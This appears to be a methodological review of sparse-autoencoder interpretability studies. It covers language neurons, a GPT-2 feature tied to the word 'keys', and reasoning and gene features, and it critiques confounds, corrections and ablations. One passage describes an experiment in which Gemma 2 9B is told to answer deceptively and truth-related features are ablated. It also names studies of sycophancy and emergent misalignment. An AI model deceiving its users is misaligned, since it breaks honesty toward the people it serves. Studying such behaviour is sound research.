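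Gurgurov and colleagues got better results by adding to the neurons' activations instead of overwriting them, with gains of up to 10% in translation scores, but the effect was modest or absent for most language pairs. Results for Hindi and Urdu improved when the researchers boosted almost any language's neurons, so at least part of the benefit wasn't specific to the language whose neurons were boosted.

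### How far each claim holds

The claim that these neurons are associated with particular languages holds, because the samples are large, the effects replicate on new text, and the selected neurons fire for far fewer languages than they would if the language labels were shuffled.

Many units are selective, but the evidence often fits a broader or different label better than the name of a single language, such as "French or Spanish", "Chinese or Japanese" or "Hindi in Devanagari". Published counts of language-specific units mostly reflect the number or share of units that the method was set to select.

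None of these studies shows that a neuron or feature responds to only one language. Even if one of Deng and colleagues' features had stayed at zero on all 900 sentences in other languages, it could still fire on one in 300 such sentences. The test also covered only nine other languages and no computer code.

There is good evidence that the neurons that pass the distribution-aware test play a causal role in producing text. The evidence is weaker for a typical neuron on a LAPE list, because a high association score doesn't determine what an intervention will do. The evidence that these neurons can make a model better at a language is weak.

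## A GPT-2 feature that predicted task failure

Researchers can test every feature, correct for the number of tests, require a large effect and still misread the result. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) looked for SAE features that are more active when a model gets a task wrong than when it gets it right. The researchers closely followed the methods of differential-expression studies, then ran three further checks that undermined their first interpretation.

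### The search

The model was GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model with 124 million parameters. The task came from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The model reads a sentence such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" and should continue with "Mary".

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi generated 300 of these prompts from four sentence templates, 29 first names, eight places and eight objects, such as "a drink", "the ball" and "the keys". They counted an answer as correct only if GPT-2's first word was the right name. GPT-2 got 239 prompts right (79.7%) and 61 wrong.

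They used an SAE with 24,576 features, trained on the input to one of the model's middle layers, and averaged each feature's activation over the last three tokens of the prompt. For each feature, they compared failures with successes using Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances. They applied Holm's correction, calculated Cohen's d and drew a volcano plot. After correction, 146 features were significant, and 105 had an absolute d above 0.8.

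Feature 17,491 ranked first, with a d of 2.93. Its average activation was 10.28 on the failures and 0.18 on the successes. Its automatically written descriptions on Neuronpedia are about encryption and "cryptographic keys". This suggested that the failures might occur because the word "keys" activates a concept from cryptography, which then disrupts the model's choice of name.

### A detector of one word

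The feature fired on all 45 prompts in which the object was "the keys" and on no others. GPT-2 failed on 42 of those 45 prompts (93.3%) and on 19 of the other 255 (7.5%).

The word "keys" accounts for almost the whole result. The published averages imply that the feature's mean activation was about 14.9 on the 42 "keys" prompts that failed and 14.5 on the three that succeeded, so the feature hardly distinguishes failure from success when the word is present. Replacing the feature with a variable that is 1 for "keys" prompts and 0 for the rest would give a d of 2.91.

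The other nine features in the top ten have a d between 2.66 and 2.90, so they probably respond to "keys" too. This was likely because the researchers averaged activations over three tokens, and in a prompt that ends "gave the keys to", one of those tokens is the object.

When they repeated the analysis without the "keys" prompts, only five features were significant and the largest d was about 1.40. Some of the drop in significant features is due to lower statistical power, since only 19 failures remained.

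The "cryptographic" part of the name has little support either. The feature fired on every prompt in which one person gave another some keys, and nothing in those prompts is about encryption. Neuronpedia has two automatic descriptions of a similar feature in a later layer of GPT-2 small, one about encryption and electronic keys and the other about keys "in various contexts". A feature that responds to keys in general could get the narrower label if its strongest examples happened to be about encryption.

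Even calling the feature "specific to the word *keys*" goes beyond the evidence, because the only alternatives tested were seven other objects. The prompts didn't include "lock", "password" or "keyboard".

It's also unclear what kind of failure the feature predicts. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the other name in 99.3% of their sentences, although the right name's average probability was only 49%. Their templates were different, but the gap suggests that in many of the 61 failures the model didn't answer with the wrong name. English speakers often follow "the keys to" with "the", as in "the keys to the car". If GPT-2 answered "the", Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's scoring would count it as a failure even if the model gave "Mary" a higher probability than "John". They released the model's answers, so this would be easy to check.

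### Eight objects, not 300 prompts

Holm's correction protects against differences that arise by chance, but this difference would appear again in any new sample from the same templates. With 3,000 prompts, the p-value would be far smaller and d would be about the same. Requiring a minimum effect size doesn't help either, because a word that appears in most of the failures and almost none of the successes produces a very large effect.

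The mistake is in the number of independent observations. The 45 "keys" prompts have different names and places, so they are good evidence that GPT-2 usually fails on this phrase in these templates. But the claim about cryptography is about which objects cause failure, so it has only eight observations, one for each object. If we shuffled the eight failure rates among the objects at random, "the keys" would get the highest rate one time in eight, so the p-value can't be lower than 0.125. That isn't significant even without a correction. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's test of whether "keys" prompts fail more often, which treats all 300 prompts as independent, gives a p-value of about 10⁻³².

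*Are You Sure You're Sure? (2026)*, which examines a benchmark for sycophancy (a model's tendency to agree with its user), calls this kind of problem a template confound. Researchers mean to vary one thing, but the template also changes another, and no reanalysis of the same data can separate the two. The remedy is to add the missing comparison, which here means objects related to cryptography that don't contain the word "keys", such as "the password", and phrases that contain "keys" but are clearly about something else, such as "the piano keys".

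More objects would also make a valid test possible. Suppose the prompts used 40 objects and the feature fired only on the five with the highest failure rates. The probability of this happening by chance is 1 in 658,008, which is below even the Bonferroni threshold of 1 in 491,520 for 24,576 tests.

Adding new objects is more reliable than making a statistical adjustment. Researchers often use cluster-robust standard errors, which allow for correlation within groups of observations, but these standard errors tend to be too small when there are few groups. *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, therefore cites a standard minimum of about 50 groups, far more than the eight objects here.

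Some interpretability studies use the right unit of analysis. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) generally combines the outputs for each prompt before comparing prompts, much as pseudobulk analysis combines the cells from one animal. In one of its experiments, treating every output as independent would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold. Grouping by prompt wouldn't have solved the problem in the GPT-2 study, though, because each prompt appeared only once but objects repeated across prompts.

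### The three checks

Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi first ablated the feature by subtracting its contribution at every token of the 45 "keys" prompts and running the rest of the model as usual. If the feature caused the failures, accuracy should have risen towards the level on the other prompts. Instead, it fell from 6.7% to 4.4%, or from three correct answers to two.

A change of one answer means little, but the absence of a large improvement is informative. If none of the 42 failures became a success, the $3/n$ rule puts the share that this ablation would repair below about 7%. Published ablations rarely include such a bound. In *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, Asiaee (2026) notes that researchers usually summarise interventions with a single number. The paper provides confidence intervals that remain valid even if researchers check the results while the experiment is still running. In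 its tests on GPT-2 small with the same name-completion task, some apparent differences between methods were not statistically supported.

For the second check, the researchers tested whether the SAE was needed to predict failure. They trained classifiers and measured each one's AUC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen failure higher than a randomly chosen success. An AUC of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

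| Input to the classifier | AUC |
|---|---|
| Feature 17,491 alone | 0.839 |
| Top 100 features | 0.927 |
| All 24,576 features | 0.933 |
| The 768 raw activations | 0.929 |

The raw activations predicted failure as well as the features did. This is a fair criticism of SAEs as tools for predicting failure, but it isn't evidence about what feature 17,491 does. The SAE computes its features from the raw activations, so it can't add information to them. Checking only for the word "keys" gives an AUC of 0.838, so the single feature's score is also what one would expect from the word alone. All four classifiers had the same advantage because the test prompts contained the same eight objects as the training prompts. Holding out whole objects would show whether any of the classifiers can predict failure on a new object.

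For the third check, they generated the 300 prompts with five random seeds, including the original. The failure rate on "keys" prompts stayed between 75.0% and 93.3%, so the effect of the phrase is robust to the choice of seed. The original run had the highest of these rates and the lowest overall accuracy, so its headline figures are somewhat exaggerated.

Feature 17,491 ranked first only in the original run. Feature 7,536 ranked first in two of the others, and features 10,960 and 19,149 in one each. These last three were all in the original top five, with a d between 2.78 and 2.90, so the change in first place does not necessarily mean the finding failed to replicate. Small changes in the prompts reordered several features that respond to the same word. A study that names only its top feature can therefore name a different one each time, even if the group of features near the top is stable.

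Rerunning the experiment with new seeds can't reveal the confound, because every run uses the same eight objects. Every run also uses the same SAE, so the reruns don't show whether another SAE would have a similar feature.

### Why activations don't determine the effect of an intervention

The feature predicted failure almost as well as the word itself, but removing it did not fix any of the failures. This can happen because, as Guo and colleagues proved, records of a model's activations and outputs do not, in general, determine what an intervention on those activations will do.

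A model with only two internal numbers, $x_1$ and $x_2$, is enough to see why. Suppose the two numbers are equal on every natural text, and the model computes

$$\text{output} = x_2 + c\,(x_1 - x_2)$$

where $c$ is a constant. On natural text the second term is always zero, so the output equals $x_2$ whatever the value of $c$. Now a researcher takes a text on which both numbers are 3 and raises $x_1$ to 4:

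| Value of $c$ | Output before | Output after raising $x_1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 3 |
| 1 | 3 | 4 |
| −5 | 3 | −2 |

In all three cases, $x_1$ correlates perfectly with the output on natural text, and every t-test, effect size and correlation is identical. But raising $x_1$ does nothing in the first case, raises the output in the second and lowers it in the third. More natural texts wouldn't help, because $x_1$ and $x_2$ always occur together in them. In the GPT-2 study, $x_1$ could be feature 17,491 and $x_2$ any other trace of the word "keys", since the prompts always contain both or neither.

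The same reasoning applies whenever an intervention moves the activations in a direction in which the data don't vary. The data then can't determine the size or the sign of the effect unless the researcher can rule out some of the ways the model might respond. The argument doesn't apply to interventions that stay within the directions in which the data do vary.

In practice, it usually does apply to the data that researchers have. Guo and colleagues analysed prompts in groups of at most 11 with the same task, answer and length. Eleven points can vary in at most ten of the thousands of possible directions, and more than 99.9% of a typical steering change lay outside the directions in which the prompts varied. A larger sample would cover more directions, but even the 300 prompts in the GPT-2 study can cover at most 299 of the 768 directions at each token.

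Researchers who have the model itself can do better, because they can compute gradients. Guo and colleagues ablated single features in four models and compared two ways of predicting whether the right answer would become more or less likely. One used the gradient for each prompt. The other used a linear probe, which estimates from natural variation how the output changes with the feature. These are the shares of ablations with some effect for which each method predicted the right direction:

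| Model | Gradient | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% |

The probes look worse than a coin toss because Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of no change as wrong. The probes used only the last token, and many features never activate there. When they fitted probes to averages over the whole prompt, almost all predicted some change, but the predictions had the opposite sign to the gradient estimates in 16% to 54% of cases, depending on the model and the type of average.

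Gradients have limits too, because they describe the effect of a small change. When Guo and colleagues steered features by five times their maximum activation, the gradient estimate was badly wrong for most of the features their discovery method selected.

### What an ablation can and can't show

Setting a feature to zero can only affect inputs on which it fires. If it fires only on one category, ablating it will affect only that category, which adds nothing to what the activations already showed about specificity. Suppose that ablating feature 17,491 had restored accuracy on the "keys" prompts and left the other 255 unchanged. This would have looked like excellent evidence that the feature's causal role was specific to keys, but the feature was already off in the other prompts, at least at the tokens the researchers recorded, so there was nothing to remove.

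A better test is to force the feature to activate in sentences about other objects, such as a ball or a book. If GPT-2 then failed on those too, that would show the feature can cause failure without the word "keys".

A successful ablation wouldn't have shown that the label was correct either. Ablating a feature removes whatever it represents, so the result would be the same whether the feature represented cryptography or the word.

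Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, report an ablation that changes a model's answers but is hard to interpret. They told Gemma 2 9B to answer deceptively when asked whether statements were true. They then selected SAE features that aligned with a probe for truth and, according to gradients, strongly affected the choice between "True" and "False". On held-out statements, ablating 28 of these features changed 12.2% of the answers. Ablating the same number of features that only aligned with the probe changed 8.5%, and ablating random features changed 1.0%.

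The comparison with random features is good evidence that the selected features affect the answer. In a test on 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and only four changed the other way. Tiwari and colleagues reasonably treat this consistency as a sign of causal control, but it doesn't show that the features represent truth. Features that only made the model more likely to answer "True" would have the same effect.

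A failed ablation is ambiguous for other reasons too. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi suggest that the damage may happen in an earlier layer, or that several features may share the causal role. The second possibility fits their data well. On the failed prompts, the average activations of the other nine features in the top ten add up to 7.3, compared with 10.3 for feature 17,491, so removing that one feature left much of the activation related to the word in place.

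The rest of the model can also compensate for what a researcher removes. Wang and colleagues identified three attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy the correct name to the output. Knocking out all three reduced the model's preference for the correct name by only 5%, because other heads took over. That result alone would suggest that the three heads hardly mattered.

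Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi's measure could also have missed an effect, because they counted only whether the first word was the right name. An ablation could double that name's probability without making it the most likely word. Removing all the features that respond to "keys" at several layers and measuring the name's probability would be a much stronger test of whether those features contribute to the failures.

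## Reasoning features

When a language model works through a problem step by step, it writes phrases such as "wait", "let's break this down" and "first, I need to", which are much rarer in ordinary prose. A feature that responds only to these phrases will therefore look like a reasoning feature in any comparison of the two kinds of text, just as a detector of the word "keys" looked like a detector of failure in GPT-2. A recurring word or phrase that can mislead researchers in this way is called a lexical confound.

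### How researchers looked for reasoning features

Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, studied a small model that the Chinese company DeepSeek had trained to imitate its reasoning model R1. Both models write a long chain of thought, the intermediate steps towards an answer, before they give the answer itself. The researchers looked for words that are more common in R1's solutions than in standard worked solutions, and chose ten that they took as signs of reasoning. They then scored each of the 65,536 features in an SAE:

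$$\text{ReasonScore}_i = \frac{\mu_i^{R}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{R}}\,H_i^{0.7} - \frac{\mu_i^{N}}{\sum_j \mu_j^{N}}$$

Here $\mu_i^R$ is the feature's average activation near any of the ten words (from two tokens before to three after), and $\mu_i^N$ is its average on all other tokens. Dividing by the totals for all features turns these averages into shares. The normalized entropy $H_i$ is 0 for a feature active near only one of the words and 1 for a feature equally active near all ten. LAPE selects features with low entropy, but this score favors high entropy to avoid detectors of a single word.

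Galichin and colleagues kept the top 0.3% of features, or about 200. They then read passages that activated these features and judged that 46 of them represented uncertainty, exploration or reflection.

Both the scores and the reading used text from a collection of reasoning traces. The method therefore compares tokens near ten words with other tokens in the same kind of trace. It never compares reasoning with other kinds of text, so it can't show whether a feature would also fire on "wait" in a novel.

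Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, found directions for reasoning behaviours without using an SAE. They had GPT-4o label the passages in which a model backtracked or expressed uncertainty, averaged the activations on those passages, and subtracted the average over all the text. On 50 new tasks, adding the backtracking direction made the model backtrack more, and subtracting it made the model backtrack less. This supports the claim that the direction causes backtracking, which could be true even if the direction only promotes the word "wait".

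*Feature Extraction and Steering for Enhanced Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compared two versions of the same solution, one in words and one in symbols, and ranked features by the absolute difference in their average activation. A high rank shows that a feature distinguishes words from symbols, not that it is specific to reasoning. *How Does Chain of Thought Think?* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein) ran models on school mathematics problems with and without worked examples in the prompt, then took the features that differed most between the two runs and copied them from one run into the other.

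### Reporting the largest of several effects

Galichin and colleagues also tested whether their features improve a model's answers. They amplified each of the 46 features on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, and kept the nine that gave the highest accuracy, plus one that shortened the answers. They then tested these ten on MATH-500 again and on two other benchmarks, AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science). Their main table gives results for seven:

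| Feature amplified | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Tokens per MATH-500 problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53.3% | 93.2% | 50.0% | 3,900 |
| 4395 | 56.7% | 95.4% | 52.0% | 4,100 |
| 16441 | 60.0% | 95.0% | 54.0% | 4,100 |
| 16778 | 56.7% | 94.0% | 51.0% | 4,700 |
| 25953 | 60.0% | 94.2% | 53.0% | 4,200 |
| 46691 | 56.7% | 94.2% | 54.0% | 4,200 |
| 61104 | 66.7% | 95.0% | 53.0% | 3,600 |
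| 3942 | 56.7% | 93.0% | 46.5% | 3,400 |

The abstract reports that amplifying the features raised accuracy by 2.2% and made the reasoning 20.5% longer. Both figures are for MATH-500, but they come from different features. Feature 4395 raised accuracy by 2.2 points and length by about 5%, while feature 16778 raised accuracy by 0.8 points and length by 20.5%. Feature 61104, which had the largest gain on AIME, slightly shortened the model's output on all three benchmarks.

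The largest of several noisy results is usually too high. AIME 2024 has 30 problems, so feature 61104's gain of 13.4 points means 20 correct answers instead of 16. Even if no problem went from right to wrong, a sign test on the four that changed gives a p-value of 0.125. Suppose steering makes no difference, and the model has a 50% chance of solving each of ten problems and always gets the same results on the other 20. The best of ten runs would still beat the average run by about 2.4 problems, or 8 points.

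The MATH-500 gains also involve double dipping, because the researchers used that benchmark to choose the features. The other two benchmarks are better evidence. On AIME, the steered model outscored the unsteered model for all seven features, and on GPQA it did so for six. But every comparison uses the same unsteered score, so if that score was low by chance, all the features would look helpful. The table also omits three of the nine top performers and includes no comparison with randomly chosen features amplified equally strongly.

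Li and colleagues' results have a similar problem. Steering raised accuracy in 10 of 12 comparisons, by at most 4.8 points. For one benchmark, they chose the feature and steering strength that worked best on 300 questions, and they appear to report accuracy on the same 300. Steering raised the number of correct answers there by seven to nine.

### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, tested directly whether such features respond to reasoning or to its vocabulary. They call a feature a "genuine reasoning feature" only if it meets three conditions:

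- It is reliably active on reasoning and much less active on other text.
- It stays inactive on other text that merely contains phrases typical of reasoning.
- Its activation stays about the same when someone rewords the reasoning without changing the logic.

To find candidate reasoning features, researchers compared 1,000 reasoning texts with 1,000 passages from the Pile, a large collection of web pages, books and papers. They recorded each feature's maximum activation in each text, ranked the features by Cohen's d and took the top 100. They repeated this in 22 configurations of model, layer, dataset and ranking method. In the 14 main configurations, the average d of the top 100 ranged from 0.68 to 1.04.

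This search meets most of the standards from genomics. It uses one number per text, a Bonferroni correction and a minimum effect size, so the association with reasoning text is secure. As in the GPT-2 study, none of these precautions can remove a lexical confound.

For each candidate feature, they found the words and short phrases on which it was most active. They inserted a few of these into ordinary passages of 64 tokens and measured how much the feature's activation rose, again as Cohen's d. They tried eight ways of inserting them, such as putting three words at the start or scattering them through the passage, and classified the feature by the largest of the eight effects.

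The paper's headline is that between 45% and 90% of the candidates responded. That range covers the 14 main configurations and counts any significant increase of at least 0.2, which is small. If activations were normally distributed, a d of 0.2 would mean that a random altered passage gives a higher activation than a random unaltered one 56% of the time. Adding up the published counts gives a more detailed picture:

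| Largest increase in activation (d) | 14 main configurations | Gemma 2 models (4 configurations) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | 614 (44%) | 15 (4%) |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | 167 (12%) | 36 (10%) |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | 255 (18%) | 127 (34%) |
| Below 0.2 or not significant | 364 (26%) | 200 (53%) |

A few words are enough to strongly activate many of the reasoning features in the newer Gemma 3 models and the DeepSeek model, but very few of those in Gemma 2. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that the Gemma 2 features depend less on individual words.

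Taking the largest of eight effects is less of a problem here than the similar mistake in the steering results. With 500 passages in each group, the standard error of d is about 0.06. If inserting words did nothing, the largest of eight effects would average about 0.09 and would reach 0.2 for fewer than 1% of features, so luck can't explain the results. Taking the largest does exaggerate the effects, and it counts a feature as word-driven if any of the eight methods activates it.

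A more serious gap is that none of the eight methods inserts random words. In one configuration, putting the words at the start of the passage had the largest effect for about 70% of the features. Ma and colleagues conclude that the presence of the words is usually enough to activate a feature. But an odd opening might change a feature's activation whatever the words are, and inserting random words would show how often this happens.

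*Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* (2026) reran the procedure and got almost the same classification, with 46, 12, 21 and 21 features in the four classes, compared with the original 46, 12, 19 and 23. The finding is therefore reproducible, but a rerun with the same eight methods doesn't supply the missing control.

### Why an SAE might prefer a cue

Ma and colleagues suggest a reason why SAEs might pick out words instead of reasoning. Suppose a model's activations on reasoning text have one part that is always the same, such as its response to "wait", and another part that varies with the problem and the phrasing. The varying part is spread over many directions. If the SAE's dictionary has exactly one feature for each direction, the penalty on activation changes each feature's ideal value $x_i$ to

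$$z_i = \text{sign}(x_i)\,\max\left(|x_i| - \frac{\lambda}{2},\ 0\right)$$

where $\lambda$ is the strength of the penalty. Every value shrinks by $\lambda/2$, and any value smaller than that becomes zero.

For example, suppose both parts have an overall size of 1 and $\lambda/2$ is 0.2. The SAE shrinks the cue's value from 1 to 0.8, keeping 64% of its squared size. If the varying part is spread evenly over 100 directions, its typical value in each is only 0.1. The SAE sets most of these values to zero and keeps about 1% of the squared size. If the same part were spread over only four directions, the SAE would keep about 50%.

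The argument assumes that the cue is the only part that stays the same. If all reasoning shared an internal state, that state would also be a stable direction, and an SAE could represent it just as efficiently. Ma and colleagues present the calculation as motivation for their experiments, not as a description of how SAEs train.

### Searching for counterexamples

Some candidates did not respond to inserted words. Ma and colleagues took up to 20 of these from each main configuration, 248 in all, and used Google's Gemini 3 Pro to look for counterexamples. Gemini received the words and passages that activated a feature most strongly and proposed what the feature detects. It then wrote ordinary passages intended to activate the feature and paraphrases of reasoning intended to leave it inactive.

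An ordinary passage counted as a counterexample if it produced more than half of the feature's maximum activation on the original reasoning samples. A paraphrase counted if it produced less than 5% of that maximum. Gemini made five attempts at each per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. Based on all the evidence, it then classified none of the 248 features as genuine, with high confidence for 236 of them. It also rejected all 117 features tested in three other models.

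Some of the counterexamples are hard to dispute. One feature in Gemma 3 was about as active on "First, I need to wipe the table" as on the start of a solution to an arithmetic problem, so it clearly detects the phrase "First, I need to". Others are less convincing. One passage that was supposed to contain no reasoning describes someone working out whether a car's tyres need air, starting with the recommended pressure on the door label. Another, supposedly a paraphrase of a reasoning passage, states that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret ambiguous queries, but contains no steps towards a conclusion.

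Counterexamples show that a feature is not exclusive to a concept, but it can still be selective for that concept. A good spam filter would fail the same kind of test, because a persistent adversary can write three harmless messages that it blocks and three spam messages that it misses. To measure selectivity, the researchers would need to know how often the feature fires on ordinary passages and paraphrases that were not written to trigger or suppress it.

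It's also unclear whether any feature could pass, since Ma and colleagues report none of any kind that did. One could check this by running the search on a feature with a well-supported label, such as Templeton and colleagues' "code error" feature, using correct code and reworded bugs as the test cases. If that feature failed too, the result for reasoning would mean much less.

If the 248 verdicts were independent, the $3/n$ rule would put the share of genuine features below 1.2%. But they come from only three models, and some come from nearby layers. In the Gemma 3 models, 11 to 32 of the top 100 features for one dataset were also in the top 100 for the other. Each configuration has about 18 features. If, for illustration, verdicts within a configuration had a correlation of 0.3, the 248 would be equivalent to about 41 independent verdicts, and the bound would rise to about 7%. If the test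 also detected only half of the genuine features, the bound would double.

### Which features did the re-test cover?

Ma and colleagues used Galichin and colleagues' SAE, but they chose their own top 100 features and did not test the original study's 46 as a group. The two selection methods can favour different features. *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality* compared 5,358 features from the DeepSeek model and found that most had a ReasonScore near zero, whatever their association with reasoning text. The 46 may be even more likely to be word detectors, because Galichin and colleagues selected features that were active near certain words, but this needs a separate test.

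Text length also matters. Ma and colleagues truncated every text to 64 tokens, while the DeepSeek model wrote about 12,400 tokens per AIME problem in Galichin and colleagues' tests. The comparison would therefore leave out most of a long reasoning trace, including most of its backtracking. This may be why so many of the features Ma and colleagues found respond to phrases that introduce a plan.

The steering experiment adds little evidence. Amplifying three features in Gemma 3 12B never improved accuracy, and on GPQA it lowered accuracy from 37.9% to 33.3%, 20.2% and 13.6%. The last score is well below the 25% expected from guessing on a four-option test, although the abstract calls the changes minimal. Steering that strong probably damaged the model's ability to answer at all, so it can't show what the features represent.

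### When the cue is part of the reasoning

One could reply to the re-test that words such as "wait" can indicate real backtracking. *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models* (2025) compared counts of "wait" and "hmm" with judgements by GPT-4o and by people, and found the counts an acceptable indicator of backtracking. A feature that detects these words could therefore usefully detect backtracking in the model's normal output, but it would miss cases where the model backtracks without using them.

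A model that has just written "wait" is likely to reconsider its answer, so a feature for the word could have a causal role in reasoning even though "reasoning feature" is the wrong name for it. If researchers measure backtracking by counting "wait", any intervention that promotes the word will appear to cause backtracking.

Galichin and colleagues have some evidence that their features do more than recognise words. When they trained an SAE on an ordinary Llama model reading reasoning traces, only 4% of the 46 features appeared. When the reasoning model read the traces, 51% or 60% appeared, depending on the order of training. A word detector should appear both times, since the text contains the same words. However, they identified features by direction, and they acknowledge that further training can rotate a feature's direction without changing what it detects.

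*Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) reports that suppressing features important for reasoning also damaged a model's ability to write formal mathematics, and concludes that reasoning and formatting are not independent. The result fits that conclusion, but the study chose the three features with the highest total activation, and removing very active features might damage many abilities. *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound* (2026) describes a feature that responds to words such as "think" and "must". It notes that the feature also fires on common function words, and does not claim that the feature causes reasoning.

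Another reply, which Ma and colleagues accept as possible, is that reasoning may be spread over many features, so that no single feature would pass their test. Chen and colleagues' results offer some support. In Pythia-2.8B, copying features from the run with worked examples into the plain run made the correct answer more probable, and randomly chosen features often helped more than the ones that differed most between the two runs. Chen and colleagues conclude that the useful information is widely distributed.

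Less interesting explanations could account for that result. The worked examples also show the model what an answer should look like, so the copied features might carry information about format. Unless the plain run also passed through the SAE, some of the change could come from replacing the model's activations with the SAE's approximation, which happens whichever features the researchers copy. Copying features from a prompt with worked examples of an unrelated task would help separate these possibilities.

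A direct test of the distributed account would be to train a classifier on many features at once, using reasoning and ordinary text, each with and without the usual phrases. If the classifier distinguished reasoning from ordinary text in new examples of all four kinds, the features together would contain the information even if no single feature represented it.

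## Features named after biological functions

Biologists have spent decades recording which genes work together and what each part of a protein does, whereas no database lists every instance of reasoning. Researchers who train SAEs on models of biological data can therefore check their features against thousands of expert labels, usually with statistical methods from genomics. These methods protect against false positives only if the researchers also choose the right comparison genes, count independent samples and require a minimum effect size.

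### An atlas of gene features

Geneformer, a model trained on the gene expression of about 30 million cells, reads a cell as a list of genes ordered by expression, so its tokens are genes instead of words. In *Sparse autoencoders reveal organized biological knowledge but minimal regulatory logic*, Kendiukhov (2026) ran 2,000 cells from a leukaemia cell line through Geneformer and trained an SAE with 4,608 features on each of its 18 layers. Of the 82,944 features in total, 82,525 were live, meaning they fired at least once on 100,000 held-out tokens.

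For each live feature, Kendiukhov took the 20 genes on which it was most active and compared them with lists of genes from five databases. Each list, called a term, typically contains the genes involved in one process, such as cell division. At an FDR of 5%, 43,241 features (52.4%) matched at least one term. The same analysis of scGPT, a similar model, gave 24,527 live features, of which 31.0% matched at least one.

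Kendiukhov concludes that Geneformer represents at least 82,525 biological concepts. But that number mostly reflects the size of the SAEs, which have 82,944 features in total (18 × 4,608), and nearly half of the features have no match.

### How enrichment testing works

Suppose the cells express 10,000 genes, and 100 of them belong to a certain pathway. Four of a feature's top 20 genes are in the pathway:

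| | In the pathway | Not in the pathway | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feature's top genes | 4 | 16 | 20 |
| Other genes | 96 | 9,884 | 9,980 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

Twenty genes drawn at random would include 0.2 pathway genes on average, so this feature has 20 times as many as expected. Fisher's exact test gives the probability of drawing at least four:

$$p = \sum_{k=4}^{20} \frac{\binom{100}{k}\binom{9900}{20-k}}{\binom{10000}{20}} \approx 0.00004$$

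Biologists call this over-representation analysis and have used it since 1999, according to *Two subtle problems with overrepresentation analysis* (2024). It tests only for association, so the feature in the example could get the pathway's name even though 16 of its top 20 genes are outside the pathway and 96 of the pathway's genes are not in its top 20. The test also leaves out every gene below the top 20, as the early work on object detectors left out every image below the top 60.

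### Which tests did the correction cover?

An FDR applies to a particular family of tests, and Kendiukhov doesn't state what the family was. If none of the features were related to any term, every match would be false, so an FDR of 5% would mean a 5% chance of finding any match in a family. The number of features that could get a match by luck therefore depends on which tests were corrected together:

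| Tests corrected together | What an FDR of 5% allows | Features matched only by luck, at worst |
|---|---|---|
| All terms, for one feature | A 5% chance of a match for each unrelated feature | About 4,100 |
| One database's terms, for one feature | A 5% chance per database, or about 23% across five independent ones | About 18,700 |
| All terms, for all features | 5% of the 336,067 matches between features and terms | About 16,800 |

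The last row assumes that every false match falls on a different feature with no true match. *paraORA*, a 2026 program for running many enrichment tests, corrects the tests for each gene list separately by default, as in the first row. The largest of the three figures is less than half of 43,241, so chance can't explain most of the matches if the test is valid.

At least one match is still a weak result when each feature has thousands of chances to match. The average matched feature has about eight terms, but these are rarely eight separate findings, because more than 99% of the matches come from three databases whose lists overlap heavily. For example, a gene that helps separate chromosomes can count towards terms for chromosome separation, mitosis and the cell cycle.

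A term can also pass because other terms overlap with it. With 5,000 terms, the Benjamini-Hochberg cut-off for the smallest p-value is 0.00001, so the pathway in the example would fail on its own. But if five overlapping terms contained the same four genes and had the same p-value of 0.00004, the cut-off for the fifth would be 0.00005, and all five would pass on the evidence of those four genes.

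Some terms are also too broad to distinguish one feature from another. Schuster (2024), in *Can sparse autoencoders make sense of gene expression latent variable models?*, matched features from a smaller model, multiDGD, to terms using a p-value cutoff of 0.01. About 82% of the 5,318 live features had at least one match, and those features averaged 95.5 terms each. The most common terms were broad ones about immune responses and signalling, and some terms matched more than 2,500 features, nearly half of the live ones.

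### Which genes could have been on the list?

Fisher's test also needs a background, which is the set of genes that could have appeared in the top 20. Kendiukhov doesn't state the background either. It should include only genes that were in Geneformer's input from the leukaemia cells. Suppose these cells express all 100 pathway genes in the example, but the background also includes 10,000 genes that they never express. The p-value would fall from 0.00004 to 0.000003, and the pathway would pass the correction for 5,000 terms even if no overlapping terms had low p-values.

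Bora, McKenzie and Ziemann (2026), in *Ten common mistakes that could ruin your enrichment analysis*, found 207 significant pathways in data from leukaemia cells when they used the right background. Using all known genes as the background added 601 false positives. In simulations with the wrong background, some pathways, including ones related to cancer, were significant for all 100 random lists of genes. The omission is common in biology too. Wijesooriya, Jadaan and colleagues (2022), in *Urgent need for consistent standards in functional enrichment analysis*, examined 186 articles and found that 95% of over-representation analyses used an inappropriate background or didn't describe it. Schuster did describe the background, which was the 13,431 genes measured in the cells.

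Only 27 (14%) of the 189 features that lined up with the main directions of variation in Geneformer's activations matched a term, which suggests that the atlas's background was not badly wrong. If the background had made almost any 20 genes look enriched, far more of these features should have matched. Drawing thousands of random lists of 20 genes from those Geneformer encountered and counting how many match a term would test this directly.

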